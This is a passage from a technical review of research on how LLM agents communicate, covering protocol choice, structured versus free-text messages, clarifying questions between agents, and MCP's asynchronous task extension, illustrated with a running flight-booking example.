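Du and colleagues also built ProtocolRouter, which chooses a protocol for each part of a system. It first rules out any protocol that lacks a required feature, such as end-to-end encryption. It then compares the rest by how well they suit the interaction, and can use earlier performance results to break ties. When neighbouring agents use different protocols, a bridge translates the messages, which adds about 0.8 ms per message. The bridge can't extend one protocol's security to another, so an A2A link does not gain ANP's protection.

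On 60 test designs with 180 parts in total, the router chose the correct protocol for 71.2% of the parts from the specifications alone, and for 81.7% when it also had performance results. The designs were built so that each part had exactly one correct answer, which is rare in real systems. Even so, the router got every part right in only a quarter of the designs with five parts.

In live runs, the router raised average successes on the document questions from A2A's 9.29 to 9.90. It also cut recovery time after crashes from 8.00 seconds to 6.55, but the choice of protocol cannot explain that improvement, because the router had chosen A2A for that scenario, and A2A alone took 8.00 seconds.

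Du and colleagues recommend choosing a protocol by workload. They suggest light, turn-based messages when a planner directs the work, simple web requests for high volumes, and protocols with strong identity checks when private data passes between organisations. ACP is now part of A2A, so the first two recommendations lead to the same standard.

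## Free text and structured messages compared on the same tasks

ProtocolBench compared whole protocols, which differ both in message format and in how they connect agents. Few experiments cleanly isolate the effect of message format, which requires keeping the agents, tasks and connections the same and changing only how the agents write to each other.

### One message in three formats

Bai and Shi (2026), in *MAS-PromptBench*, ran the same teams of agents with three message formats. In their example, one agent has looked up whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood share a nationality and reports to the next. With free text, it writes a few ordinary sentences. In the semi-structured format, it fills in labelled slots, such as status, evidence, confidence and next step, in its own words. In the structured format it writes JSON, shortened here:

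```json
{
  "status": "completed",
  "confidence": "high",
  "summary": "Both are American.",
  "next": "Pass the answer to the writer.",
  "payload": {
    "evidence": [
      { "source": "Ed Wood (Wikipedia)", "fact": "Born in New York State" }
    ],
    "answer_candidate": "yes"
  }
}
```

Bai and Shi describe these slots as limited to predefined options, but in the example only a few, such as `status` and `confidence`, can be. The summary and the evidence are in ordinary language, so even their strictest format mixes predefined options with free text.

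The agents ran on Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, with its thinking mode (lengthy reasoning before answering) turned off. They worked on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems. Bai and Shi tried four arrangements: agents that answer separately and vote, a chain, a coordinator with workers, and a group in which every agent writes to every other agent.

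The paper's headline figures are gains of 1.6 points for free text, 2.4 for semi-structured messages and 4.3 for structured ones. These are not differences in accuracy between the formats. They show how much the score under each format rose after GEPA, an automatic optimiser, had rewritten the agents' instructions. The absolute scores, in per cent and averaged over both tasks and all four arrangements, give a different picture:

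| Message format | Original instructions | After GEPA | After MIPRO, a second optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 21.1 | 22.8 | 21.3 |
| Semi-structured | 18.6 | 21.0 | 23.4 |
| Structured | 17.9 | 22.1 | 24.1 |

With the original instructions, free text scored about 3 points higher than structured messages. GEPA nearly closed the gap, and MIPRO put structured messages ahead by almost 3. Much of that lead comes from a single result, a jump from 28% to 48% on HotpotQA in the group where every agent writes to every other. Without that combination of task and arrangement, the lead is about 1 point. The test sets also seem small. Every LiveCodeBench score is an even percentage, which suggests 50 problems, so each problem would change the score by 2 points.

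Bai and Shi think optimisation works better with structured messages because an improvement in one agent's work is more likely to reach the others intact. That may be right, but agents using structured messages also performed worse before optimisation, so they had more room to improve.

The agents that answer separately and vote still scored 28% on HotpotQA with free text, 20% with the semi-structured format and 22% with JSON. These agents send each other no messages, so the differences must come from chance or from having to write in the format.

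### Messages that software helps to write

Chu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MASBench*, tested agents that each see only part of the situation. In their game, four to eight agents collect wood, sand and stone on a grid and carry them to warehouses with limited room for each material. An agent sees only the squares around it and can send one message to one teammate per round. With the benchmark's message component switched on, a message might look like this:

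```
STATE: id=Agent_0; loc=(2,14); carry=none; goal=explore; action=RIGHT
OBS: warehouse@(3,15); remaining sand=8, stone=20
MSG: You could bring your sand here.
```

The software writes the STATE line from the game's records. The model chooses a subject, such as a resource or a warehouse, and writes the MSG sentence. The software then adds an OBS line based on the sender's evidence. Before a message goes out, the software rejects coordinates, quantities and capacity claims that this evidence does not support. This check can catch a number the sender made up, which a schema would miss because it could check only that `sand` holds a number.

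The example is adapted from a recorded game. An agent was carrying four units of sand, and the only warehouse it could see had no room for them. A teammate sent it a message about another warehouse that it couldn't see, and delivering the sand there raised the team's score from 8 to 12.

The table shows results with the component off and on, when a model decides whether to send a message and to whom. Scores are percentages of what a planner with the full map achieved. The last column counts everything the model wrote while producing messages, including its decisions about whom to contact.

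| Model | Score, off → on | Tokens sent, off → on | All tokens written, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 59.0 → 60.7 | 3,916 → 2,105 | 10,016 → 3,587 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.6 → 30.4 | 1,984 → 1,592 | 3,454 → 3,360 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 59.0 → 60.1 | 2,527 → 1,857 | 4,086 → 4,063 |
| Qwen-Plus | 59.8 → 62.1 | 3,548 → 2,167 | 5,342 → 4,436 |

The gains in score are small, and Chu and colleagues do not report how much the five runs on each map varied. But the score rose in all 16 combinations of model, map size and method of choosing the recipient, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance alone. Letting a model choose the recipient, instead of picking a teammate at random, raised the score more, by between 2.4 and 6.6 points.

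The messages shrank by 20 to 46%, but the total number of tokens written barely changed for two of the four models. The experiment also turns on the computed line, the checks and the one-sentence limit together, so it can't show which of them helped.

A receiver can still misuse a claim that was checked before it was sent. In another recorded game, an agent stood on a warehouse and saw that it had no room for sand, but a teammate had reported room there two and three rounds earlier. The agent put the conflict down to "a sync lag", trusted the teammate's messages and failed to unload. Chu and colleagues suggest making it clearer in messages how recent the information is, but the three-line format has no field for this.

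#### Labels and votes

In another of the benchmark's tasks, two agents each hold half the evidence for a question. In the structured version, they label each line as a question, a response or a final answer, much as KQML's performatives did. Scores rose for all five models tested, by 0.8 to 7.4 points, and the agents sent 45 to 73% fewer tokens.

In one task, two agents had to work out which of two fictional authors had won more awards. In free conversation, the first agent saw no awards for one author in its half of the evidence and gave a wrong answer before its partner had said anything. In the structured version, it asked its partner, learned of four awards and answered correctly.

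The labels may not account for all of the difference, because the structured version's instructions also included thinking step by step, and the current version requires the first message to contain a question. The token counts are not quite comparable either, because agents in free conversation sent their partners everything they wrote, including any reasoning, while agents in the structured version sent only a marked block.

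The largest gains came in a task where five agents had to find a free 20-minute slot without revealing their calendars. When they discussed it freely, with a shared record of proposals, they succeeded in 2 to 40% of cases, depending on the model. With a fixed sequence of proposals and votes, all in JSON, they succeeded in 42 to 63.5%.

In one failure without the voting format, four agents had voted yes to a slot that suited everyone, and the fifth replied only with "Day 4 08:00-08:20." The agent keeping track did not count this as a yes, and the group ran out of time. With the voting format, all five agents recorded a 1 for the same slot, which settled the meeting. This comparison changes the procedure as well as the format, though votes are hard to count without an agreed way of writing them.

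*Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) reports even larger effects from a system built on A2A. Its agents exchange typed messages, have set inputs and outputs, and must pass a check before moving to the next stage. On short programming tasks, the system had 34 failures with DeepSeek-V3, compared with 112 for agents built on the MetaGPT framework. With GPT-4.1-nano, it had 92, compared with 256. The study did not test the three changes separately, so the contribution of the message format is unknown.

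#### Shorter messages, and labels that did not help

Wrapping text in a structure saves few tokens by itself. *LDP* (2026), which proposes another agent protocol, compares plain text with the same text in A2A's JSON and with messages whose typed fields replace some of the wording. Plain text used 1,215 tokens, A2A's JSON 1,128 and the typed fields 765. Plain text and typed fields had similar quality scores (5.54 and 5.70).

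The same experiments cast doubt on the value of one popular message field, the sender's confidence. An agent that combined other agents' answers scored 7.65 with accurate information about how confident each one was and 7.85 without it, a difference well within chance. The paper concludes that such information is useful only if the receiver can trust it.

### What a strict format costs the writer

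Requiring a model to write in a fixed format can make its answers worse, which may explain why free text led early in Bai and Shi's experiment. Tam and colleagues documented the effect in 2024. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measured it in ten newer models, using ordinary text, JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX.

On tests of mathematics, science and logic, each of the six open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) was less accurate on average when required to use a set format, by 0.9 to 6.6 points. Of the four closed models, GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano improved slightly.

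In the open-weight models, the format had a statistically significant effect in 39 combinations of model, task and format. In 36 of them, the effect was already present when the prompt only asked for the format. Many systems also enforce the format by constrained decoding, in which software blocks any token that would break the format's rules, and researchers had mostly looked there for the cause of the loss. Constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs from 56 to 92% but did not make the answers more accurate.

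The more likely cause is that a format changes how much of its reasoning a model writes down. Structured answers were shorter than free-text answers 71% of the time, and correct answers became wrong most often where the length changed most.

This suggests letting the model reason freely and formatting the result afterwards. When Lee and colleagues did this in two separate calls, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell significantly in only 2. The second call roughly doubles the number of tokens. Turning on thinking mode avoids the second call, but it helped in 43 comparisons and hurt in 11.

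#### Long forms and short ones

How much accuracy a model loses also depends on the format's length and the task's difficulty. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave models 100 hard mathematics problems and a long JSON schema with fields for the known values, the approach, each step and its verification. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without the schema, but with it Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% and GPT-4o-mini from 62.3% to 34.3%.

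Haiku mostly ran out of output tokens. When Fan raised the limit from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, Haiku scored 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini had not reached the original limit, and raising it did not improve its score.

The length of the form probably explains why Fan found a loss for Haiku and Lee and colleagues did not. Lee's mathematics formats required little more than the reasoning and the answer. When Fan used a similarly short schema, Haiku scored 90.3%, slightly above its free-text score. But a schema with only an answer field cut GPT-4o's score from 56% to 17%, because it left the model nowhere to work out the answer.

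Letting the models reason first and format afterwards recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss with the long schema and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. The evidence that the strongest models are immune to this loss is weaker. On a competition mathematics test of 133 problems, Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven fewer when it had to use JSON, though the difference could be due to chance. When Fan later repeated Sonnet's test with the long schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, far below its original result. Fan attributes this to changes in the provider's service, which outsiders can't check.

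Models also differ in how well they handle particular formats. *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools* (2026) compares tool calls written in words with structured ones across 14 models. Two models scored zero with structured calls, mostly because they could not produce valid JSON, but scored 39% and 34% with calls written in words. GPT-5 did about equally well with both formats, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 33.7 points higher with structured calls.

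#### What this means for agents' messages

All these tests involve a single model answering a question or calling a tool. Writing a message to another agent is often easier, because a subagent usually finishes its work before it reports and then only has to format the result. Today's leading models also normally reason before they answer. The risk from requiring a structured format is greatest when a small model has to solve a problem while filling in a long form.

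The agents in Bai and Shi's experiment were close to that situation. Bai and Shi sensibly turned thinking off so that differences in hidden reasoning would not affect the comparison, but their scores may therefore understate how well structured messages would work for agents that think first.

Developers can also create the problem by accident. GPT-4o-mini scored 10% on Fan's mathematics problems when it had to submit its answer as a function call, because it started filling in the values immediately. A developer who presents other agents as tools, as Eon does, should let the orchestrator's model think or write ordinary text before calling them.

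### Passing internal states instead of text

Some researchers skip the written message and pass the sending model's internal state directly to the receiver. This is usually the key-value cache, the numbers a model has computed and stored for the text it has processed so far. Text loses some of that information, and the sender has to write it token by token before the receiver can process it again. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, trained a small adapter that translates one model's cache for another. In early experiments with agents that had different contexts, they report answers 7.5% better on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, and communication 8.5 times as fast as with text. A gain like this doesn't prove that the receiver used the content of the message, so *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) uses a control in which the receiver gets the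 cache from a different example. The method also needs access to both models' internals, as *Beyond tokens* (2026) points out, so it can't be used with most agents run by other companies. The log contains only numbers, so nobody can read what one agent told another, and a program can't compare a claim with the evidence as the software in MASBench does.

### Which parts to fix

Fixed fields are easiest to justify for information that a program can fill in from its own records, such as the sender, the task or the time of an observation. The model then doesn't have to write these fields and can't get them wrong. Fixed fields also seem worthwhile for labels that separate a question from an answer, or a yes from a no, because the labels are short and the meeting task showed that leaving them out can cause problems. Values that a program acts on, such as a price limit, also seem to belong in fixed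 fields. Where possible, software should check these values against evidence as well as a schema.

Reasoning is better done in free text, before the agent fills in any fields. Explanations, plans and unusual requests also belong in free text. There is less reason to require a long list of fields that no program uses, or a confidence rating that nobody has tested.

On this pattern, the booking agent's question about Springfield might look like this:

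```
STATE: sender=booking-agent; task=task-7; status=input-required
OBS: fares found: SPI (Illinois) $280; BDL (near Springfield, Massachusetts) $240
MSG: Which Springfield does your client mean?
```

The software can supply the first line and check both fares against the search results, which leaves the model only the question to write.

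## AgentAsk: clarifying questions at the handoff

A booking agent can ask which Springfield a client means only if its protocol gives it a way to send the question and its model decides to ask. Yuan and colleagues used the specifications of 18 protocols to give each one full, partial or no marks on nine features. Thirteen protocols got full marks for transport, and about as many did for schemas. Only a few, including A2A and Agora, got full marks for clarification, and ten got none. Support was also uneven for shared context and for verification (checking that a result matches what the sender intended).

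MCP got no marks for any of these three. That is a little harsh in the case of clarification, because MCP has let a tool's server ask the user for missing information since June 2025. The server's developer still has to work out when the server should ask.

WildCard AI's agents.json format describes web services so that agents can call them. Each call is independent and must include every required value, so the service cannot ask a follow-up question. A developer who wants the agent to check a value such as the city first has to put that instruction in the agent's prompt or write code around the call.

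A2A has a state for tasks that are waiting for input, and Agora's agents can go back to ordinary language. In both, the model decides when to ask for clarification. Yuan and colleagues regard rules that developers hide in prompts and wrapper code as technical debt, meaning shortcuts that save work now but create more later. For example, a planner prompted to confirm every city cannot check whether another company's booking agent does the same.

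### What goes wrong between agents

In *AgentAsk*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) audited 824 logs of agents working together and found four types of error in the agents' messages to each other. Several annotators classified the errors and agreed closely (0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The most common error was signal corruption (36.8%), in which a message contains a wrong value, unit or structure and later agents treat it as correct. In one task, a student reads a third of a 120-page book on Monday and a quarter of the remainder on Tuesday. An agent calculated Tuesday's reading as a quarter of the whole book and told the next agent that 50 pages were left instead of 60.

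In a data gap (29.1%), the message leaves out something the next agent needs. For example, one agent planned a function that extends a string into a palindrome. It assumed the string would never be empty and included no check for this, so the program would have crashed on an empty string.

Referential drift (27.3%) means that a name or symbol stops referring to the same thing. In a puzzle about two egg hunters, Tank and Emma, an agent dropped the round numbers from its symbols. It then subtracted 20 from Emma's first-round total, instead of Tank's, to get Tank's second-round total. Its equations give 200 eggs for the other hunters instead of the correct 220.

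The rarest type was the capability gap (6.8%), in which a task goes to the wrong agent. For example, an agent in the role of an economist answered "2 years" to a question about how much a tree had grown, when the correct answer was 21 metres.

The four shares add up to 100%, so they measure how the classified errors divide, not how many failures had other causes. In all four examples, the original task contains the information needed to correct the mistake. The palindrome task, for instance, uses an empty string as its example. The request for a flight to Springfield is different, because rereading it won't reveal which city the client meant.

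### What the module sees and decides

FIPA's `not-understood` depends on the receiver noticing a problem. AgentAsk instead places a separate small model, the clarifier, between the agents. The clarifier reads each message after the sender has finished writing it and before the receiver gets it. Its input also includes the user's request or the current subtask, the names of the sender and receiver, and some recent context.

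The clarifier then makes three choices: whether to ask, whom to ask and what to ask. Its prompt lists the four error types and tells it to ask one short question, usually to the sender. It should stay silent if the missing value is obvious or makes no difference, or if the next agent can fix the problem without new information. For the flight, its output might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "DG",
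  "to_agent": "trip-planner",
  "question": "Which Springfield, Illinois or Massachusetts?"
}
```

`DG` stands for data gap. If the clarifier has no question, it sets the type to `NONE` and the message goes through unchanged.

Lin and colleagues trained the clarifier in two stages. In the first, a large model labelled each logged message with an error type (or `NONE`), an agent to ask and a question, and the small model learned to produce the same labels. But imitation can't teach the small model whether a question would have helped, because the effect only appears later in the task.

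The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different choices and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The score for each message is

*α* × *useful* − *λ* × max(*c* − 1, 0) + *format*

Here *useful* is 1 if the clarifier asks and the message then needs no further question, −1 if it asks and has to ask again, and 0 if it doesn't ask. *c* is the number of recent questions; the first adds no penalty, and each further one increases it. The last term is a small bonus for output in the right format, and *α* and *λ* set the weights. When the task ends, the clarifier also gets a reward if the final answer is correct, and this reward counts for more as training goes on.

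Under this formula, a pointless question also earns the full point if no second question follows it, so the penalty and the reward for the final answer have to discourage such questions.

### Gains and costs

Lin and colleagues added the clarifier to four existing multi-agent frameworks whose agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model. They trained Qwen3-4B as the clarifier and also tried GPT-5 in that role as an approximate upper limit. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four frameworks, and the gain in percentage points.

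| Benchmark | No clarifier | Gain, trained Qwen3-4B | Gain, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.4 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 51.2 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 91.3 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 82.4 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 79.2 | 4.3 | 5.7 |

AgentAsk's headline accuracy gain of up to 4.69 points is GPT-5's average gain in one framework. The trained clarifier's average gains ranged from 3.29 to 3.45 points, about three quarters of GPT-5's.

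In the three frameworks with detailed figures, however, the trained clarifier added 3 to 10% to the cost of a run, while GPT-5 added 18 to 44%. The trained clarifier also made runs 3 to 19% slower, although the abstract reports a delay below 10%.

A single question resolved 82.5% of the data gaps that the clarifier asked about and 75.4% of the corrupted signals. It resolved only 58.3% of the cases of referential drift and 49.5% of the capability gaps.

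#### How much came from training

In the framework MasRouter, most of the Qwen clarifier's gain in accuracy came from the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. The clarifier raised accuracy by an average of 0.5 points after imitation alone and 3.3 points after both stages. Llama-3.2-3B gained 0.6 points after both stages, and GPT-4o-mini gained 1.1 points with no special training. Lin and colleagues present the method's efficiency as independent of the clarifier's model, but the larger gain in accuracy appeared only with Qwen.

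AgentAsk also reports tests on MBPP in MasRouter with parts of the reward removed. Accuracy was 79.0% without a clarifier and 83.6% with the full version. It fell to 80.1% without the reward for useful questions and to 81.3% without the penalty for frequent ones. With only the reward for the final answer, accuracy was 79.7%, and the extra cost rose from 7.7% to 13.2%. It makes sense that the clarifier needs feedback on individual messages, because it is hard to tell from a correct final answer which question in a long exchange helped.

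Some of the results need checking. One table compares AgentAsk's training method with PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method, but all 20 PPO scores are identical to the scores with no clarifier, which may well be a copying error. In a second run with different settings, the average gains were slightly smaller, at 2.6 to 3.3 points, and one of the 20 scores fell.

It is also unclear whether the clarifier is asking for information or correcting the message. On the reading problem, it asked whether the quarter referred to the remainder "rather than the whole book", which practically gives the sender the answer. An extra model that corrected each message might do just as well, but Lin and colleagues did not test one. Their results are good evidence that checking messages between agents catches mistakes, but weaker evidence that asking questions helps when only the other agent has the answer.

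### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the booking agent estimates a 60% chance that the client means Springfield, Illinois. A ticket to the wrong city costs $300, and a question costs $5, counting the delay and the client's time. If the agent books Illinois without asking, it is wrong 40% of the time, for an average cost of 0.4 × $300 = $120, compared with $5 for asking.

More generally, if the chance of error is *e*, a mistake costs *L* and a question costs *q*, asking is cheaper when

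*e* × *L* > *q*

With these prices, the two sides are equal when *e* is 5/300, or about 1.7%. The agent should therefore ask unless it is more than about 98.3% sure of the city. If it could cancel a wrong ticket for $20, the threshold for *e* would rise to 5/20, or 25%.

The calculation does not justify asking about everything. Suppose 50 of 1,000 requests are as ambiguous as this one, and the agent misreads one in a thousand of the rest.

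| Policy | Cost of questions | Cost of mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | $0 | $6,285 | $6,285 |
| Always ask | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Ask about the 50 ambiguous requests | $250 | $285 | $535 |

Most of the saving comes from choosing the right requests. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with missing details, reports that current agents lack a reliable way to ask only when the information is worth the interruption.

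A model would need to estimate its chance of error accurately to apply the formula directly, and telling a 1% risk from a 3% risk is hard. Developers can avoid some of this with ordinary code. If a search for the destination returns two cities and the next step is a payment, the program can require a question however confident the model is. It can let the agent search for fares without asking, because searching for the wrong city does almost no harm.

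### Guessing when they should ask

Agents often guess when the calculation favours asking. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. One version of each task was sound, and the other had a single flaw, such as a missing value, an ambiguous action or a tool that failed. On the flawed version, the agent had to refuse or ask for clarification.

The models handled 80.6% of the sound tasks correctly but only 59.1% of the flawed ones. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. These models date from May 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. But being better at the tasks did not reliably make the models better at judging when to stop. The benchmark scores a refusal the same as a question, so it doesn't measure how often the models asked something useful.

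How serious a mistake would be also had little effect on the models' responses. A judge model classed 63.0% of responses as refusals or requests for clarification when a task would change something, such as a booking, and 62.0% when it only called for a report. In one example, an agent told to cancel a flight and rebook cancelled it before finding that no suitable alternative existed, by which point a question could no longer save the original seat.

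Research assistants have a similar problem. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details from questions and gave both versions to three agents that search the web and write long reports. They based these removals on 176 pairs of real queries in which researchers had added details after seeing a first answer. The added details were mostly limits on scope (45% of pairs), technical terms (37%) and preferences about the answer (33%).

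Removing the scope or a technical term usually made the reports significantly less useful, but their citations stayed about as accurate, so a user could get a well-sourced answer to the wrong question. All three agents most often failed to notice that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and continued.

In three of four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports by agents that had noticed no gap. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because agents notice mainly the more serious gaps, which are also the hardest to fill by guessing. Stating an assumption gives the reader a chance to correct it, but an orchestrator may drop the assumption when it summarises the report, and then the user never sees it.

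### Rewarding questions for what they reveal

Several methods from 2026 train models to choose questions by information gain, the amount by which the answer should reduce uncertainty. If there is a 60% chance that the client means Springfield, Illinois, and a 40% chance that they mean Springfield, Massachusetts, the uncertainty is 0.97 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Asking "Which Springfield?" would remove all of it, while "Is this trip for business?" would remove none unless the client always visited one of the cities for work.

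Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small clarifier, Qwen3-1.7B, for agents that help customers of a shop or an airline. An exact calculation would have to consider every goal a customer might have and every possible answer. Instead, they score each question after the customer has replied:

*R* = (log *P*(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log *P*(goal | conversation)) / *n*

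The first term measures how likely the customer's true goal is under the clarifier's model after the exchange, and the second measures the same thing before it. Dividing by *n*, the number of tokens in the goal, keeps long goals from counting for more. The reward is zero if the clarifier doesn't ask, so a distracting question scores worse than not asking. In training, a second model simulated the customer and revealed details only when the question was specific, because an overly helpful customer would have led to rewards for vague questions.

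Across five agents, the trained clarifier raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3% and asked about 1.2 questions per task. Qwen3-8B, an untrained clarifier more than four times the size, asked 2.6 questions per task, and success fell to 23.0%. When Deng and colleagues varied the limit on questions, success peaked at a moderate limit and then levelled off or declined. They think that unnecessary exchanges clutter the agent's context, a drawback not included in the $5 in the flight example.

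Questions also can't fix every failure. When requests were vague, one of the five agents, which also ran on Qwen3-8B, succeeded in 15.4% of tasks without a clarifier and 17.8% with the trained one. It succeeded in only 18% even when it had the complete request from the start, so nearly all of its failures had causes other than missing information.

#### Learning when to ask as well as what

Rewarding a model for informative questions doesn't by itself teach it to ask them. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) tested this in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, using Qwen2.5-7B on questions about financial tables. Some of the questions were ambiguous because they left out the year. When the prompt let the model choose whether to ask, it asked for clarification on 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones. After learning from example conversations, it never asked for clarification.

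Li and colleagues then used two rewards. The first compares the probability that a fixed copy of the model assigns to the correct answer with and without the user's reply. The second gives a bonus for asking for clarification when a question is ambiguous, and a penalty for failing to ask about an ambiguous question or for asking about a clear one. With these rewards, the model asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones, and its answers improved considerably.

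Only 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so about three in five of its requests for clarification would still have been unnecessary. Whether that is acceptable depends on *q* and *L*. At $5 a question and $300 a mistake, asking this often would be worthwhile, but it might irritate users of a service that answers quick factual queries.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) uses only a prompt. At each step, the agent rates its confidence in the next action and, separately, how incomplete the request seems. It asks for clarification when the second rating passes a threshold. Using two ratings separates a request for "a shirt" with no size from a clear request that matches many similar shirts. On household tasks, half of which lacked a detail, the method's F1 score was 73% higher than that of a single confidence rating. F1 here combines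 how well a method catches vague requests and how well it leaves clear ones alone.

None of these rewards accounts for the cost of a mistake. If a traveller is equally likely to want a window or an aisle seat, asking about the seat yields 1 bit, slightly more than asking about Springfield. But if a wrong seat costs the traveller $10, guessing the seat costs $5 on average, while guessing the city costs $120. An agent that can ask only one question should ask about the city, so a developer would need to combine information gain with the cost of each error.

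### Asking an agent instead of a person

Most of this research concerns questions to users. In the experiments by Deng and by Li, the "user" was another language model, so the questions already went from one model to another. But the simulated user had the correct goal in its prompt, whereas a real orchestrator may have no more information than the agent that sends the question.

In the flight example, if the client told the planner only "Springfield", the planner might answer "Illinois" because that is the likelier city. The booking agent would then pay $5 for the question and still be wrong 40% of the time, for an average cost of $125, compared with $120 if it had not asked. It would also have a confident answer on record. If *r* is the chance of error that remains after the answer, asking is worthwhile only when (*e* − *r*) × *L* > *q*. The planner should therefore be able to reply that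 it doesn't know and pass the question on to the client.

Two agents that run on the same model may also make the same assumptions. If both take "Springfield" to mean the one in Illinois, neither will see a reason to ask, and one agent's confirmation is only weak evidence that the other guessed correctly. This is a reason to attach the original request to the subtask, so that the receiver can check whether the planner's answer came from the client.

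Agents don't lose patience with questions, and a short exchange may cost only a few cents in tokens. At 2 cents, the threshold for a $300 mistake falls to about one in 15,000. Delay can matter much more, for example if several other agents need the ticket before they can book hotels and cars. Agents can also question each other indefinitely, so a developer needs to limit the number of rounds and decide what happens when agents reach that limit.

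Choosing whom to ask is harder in a team than with one user. In *Right Answers, Wrong States* (2026), a coordinating agent names one agent and one short question at a time, since each agent may hold private information. Labeling questions by type could also help. *Drift-Bench* (2026) gives agents five kinds of clarification, including asking for a missing value, asking which reading is correct and asking for confirmation before a risky step. All of them go to a simulated user, but a program could use the same labels to send a question about a missing date to the planner and a request to confirm a $300 payment to the client.

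There is less direct evidence on questions between agents, but it also suggests that they ask too few. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) describes a type of failure in which every message is well formed and "what is missing is a question". For example, a coding agent may infer from the name of a colleague's function what it returns, instead of asking. In *PARLEY* (2026), where agents holding different information solve puzzles together, 17.4% of the classified failures involved vague, wordy or redundant messages. One agent submitted "pink flip-flop" as a missing object, learned that it was wrong and submitted it again, while its partner kept describing the remaining differences vaguely.

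*MECoBench* (2026), which tests agents that move objects around a simulated home, found that teams that asked more questions succeeded less often. Those teams also had more objects to move and were stuck more often, so the questions were probably a sign of trouble that had already started. Because logs can make questions look harmful in this way, researchers who want to measure whether questions help would need to give the same teams the same tasks with and without the chance to ask.

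A clear answer doesn't guarantee cooperation. In *CooperBench* (2026), programming agents that could message each other still failed because they broke commitments or misjudged what their partners were doing. If the planner answers "Illinois" and the booking agent agrees, the planner still has to check that the ticket is for SPI.

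## Async-RBench: results that arrive while the receiver is working

An agent that keeps working while it waits for replies can save a lot of time. Suppose a trip planner has 15 minutes of its own work to do and gives subagents three searches that take 4, 6 and 20 minutes. If it waits for each search to finish before starting the next, the job takes 45 minutes. If it starts all three at once but waits for them before doing its own work, the job takes 35. If it works while they run, the job could take 20 minutes, plus the time to add the results to its work.

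Judged on time alone, carrying on is better than waiting. Even if the last result forces the planner to redo all its own work, it finishes in about 35 minutes, the same as if it had waited. The danger is that the planner may not notice that a result affects its work, or may already have done something it can't undo, such as paying for a hotel near the wrong airport.

Results can also arrive twice or incomplete, rely on facts that have since changed, or contradict one another. An agent that waits for all the results can run into most of these problems too, but it can compare the results before it acts on any of them.

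### Tasks in MCP

The MCP standard is moving from waiting to asynchronous exchange. By default, a client that calls an MCP tool waits until the server responds (Agentic AI Foundation, *Handle Long-Running MCP Tool Calls with the Tasks Extension*). In November 2025, MCP added an experimental feature called tasks, which let the client collect a result later. But if the server needed more information during the job, the client had to make a second call, which blocked until the whole job was over. *Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026) calls this a "blocking trap" and proposes the design that replaced it.

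Model Context Protocol (2026) released that design on 28 July as an optional extension. When a client calls a slow tool, the server can now reply at once with a handle for the task, shortened here:

```json
{
  "resultType": "task",
  "taskId": "786512e2",
  "status": "working",
  "ttlMs": 3600000,
  "pollIntervalMs": 5000
}
```

The server decides whether to create a task, but can create one only if the client has declared support for the extension. It must save the task before it sends the handle. The client then calls `tasks/get` at the suggested interval, here five seconds, until the task ends. After the time in `ttlMs`, here an hour, the server may delete the task.

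If the server needs the client to specify which Springfield it means, it changes the status to `input_required` and includes the question, under a key, in its next reply. The client answers with a separate call, `tasks/update`. If the client polls again before the user has answered, it gets the same question under the same key, so it can recognise the duplicate. The server should ignore a second answer to the same key. Chang and McCaffrey separated reading from answering so that a client can safely repeat `tasks/get`. In an earlier draft, one call did both, and repeating it could have submitted an answer twice.

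A client can ask to cancel a task at any time. As in A2A, the server has to acknowledge the request but doesn't have to stop the work, according to Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*.

Polling frees the connection, but the model may still wait as long as before, because the extension lets client software poll in the background and give the model only the finished result. For the experimental version, Model Context Protocol (2025) suggested that the server supply a short message for the client to pass to the model immediately, so that the model could continue with other work.

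#### When the first reply is lost

The server creates the task's identifier, so a client that never receives the first reply can't ask about the task. TinyFish's *MCP's New Tasks Primitive Formalizes the Handoff Problem* pointed out that under the experimental version, such a client can't retry without risking a duplicate. The July version has the same weakness. It also removed the call that listed a client's tasks, because MCP no longer has sessions and servers couldn't reliably match tasks to clients. An MCP client therefore can't look for a lost task the way an A2A client can with `ListTasks`.

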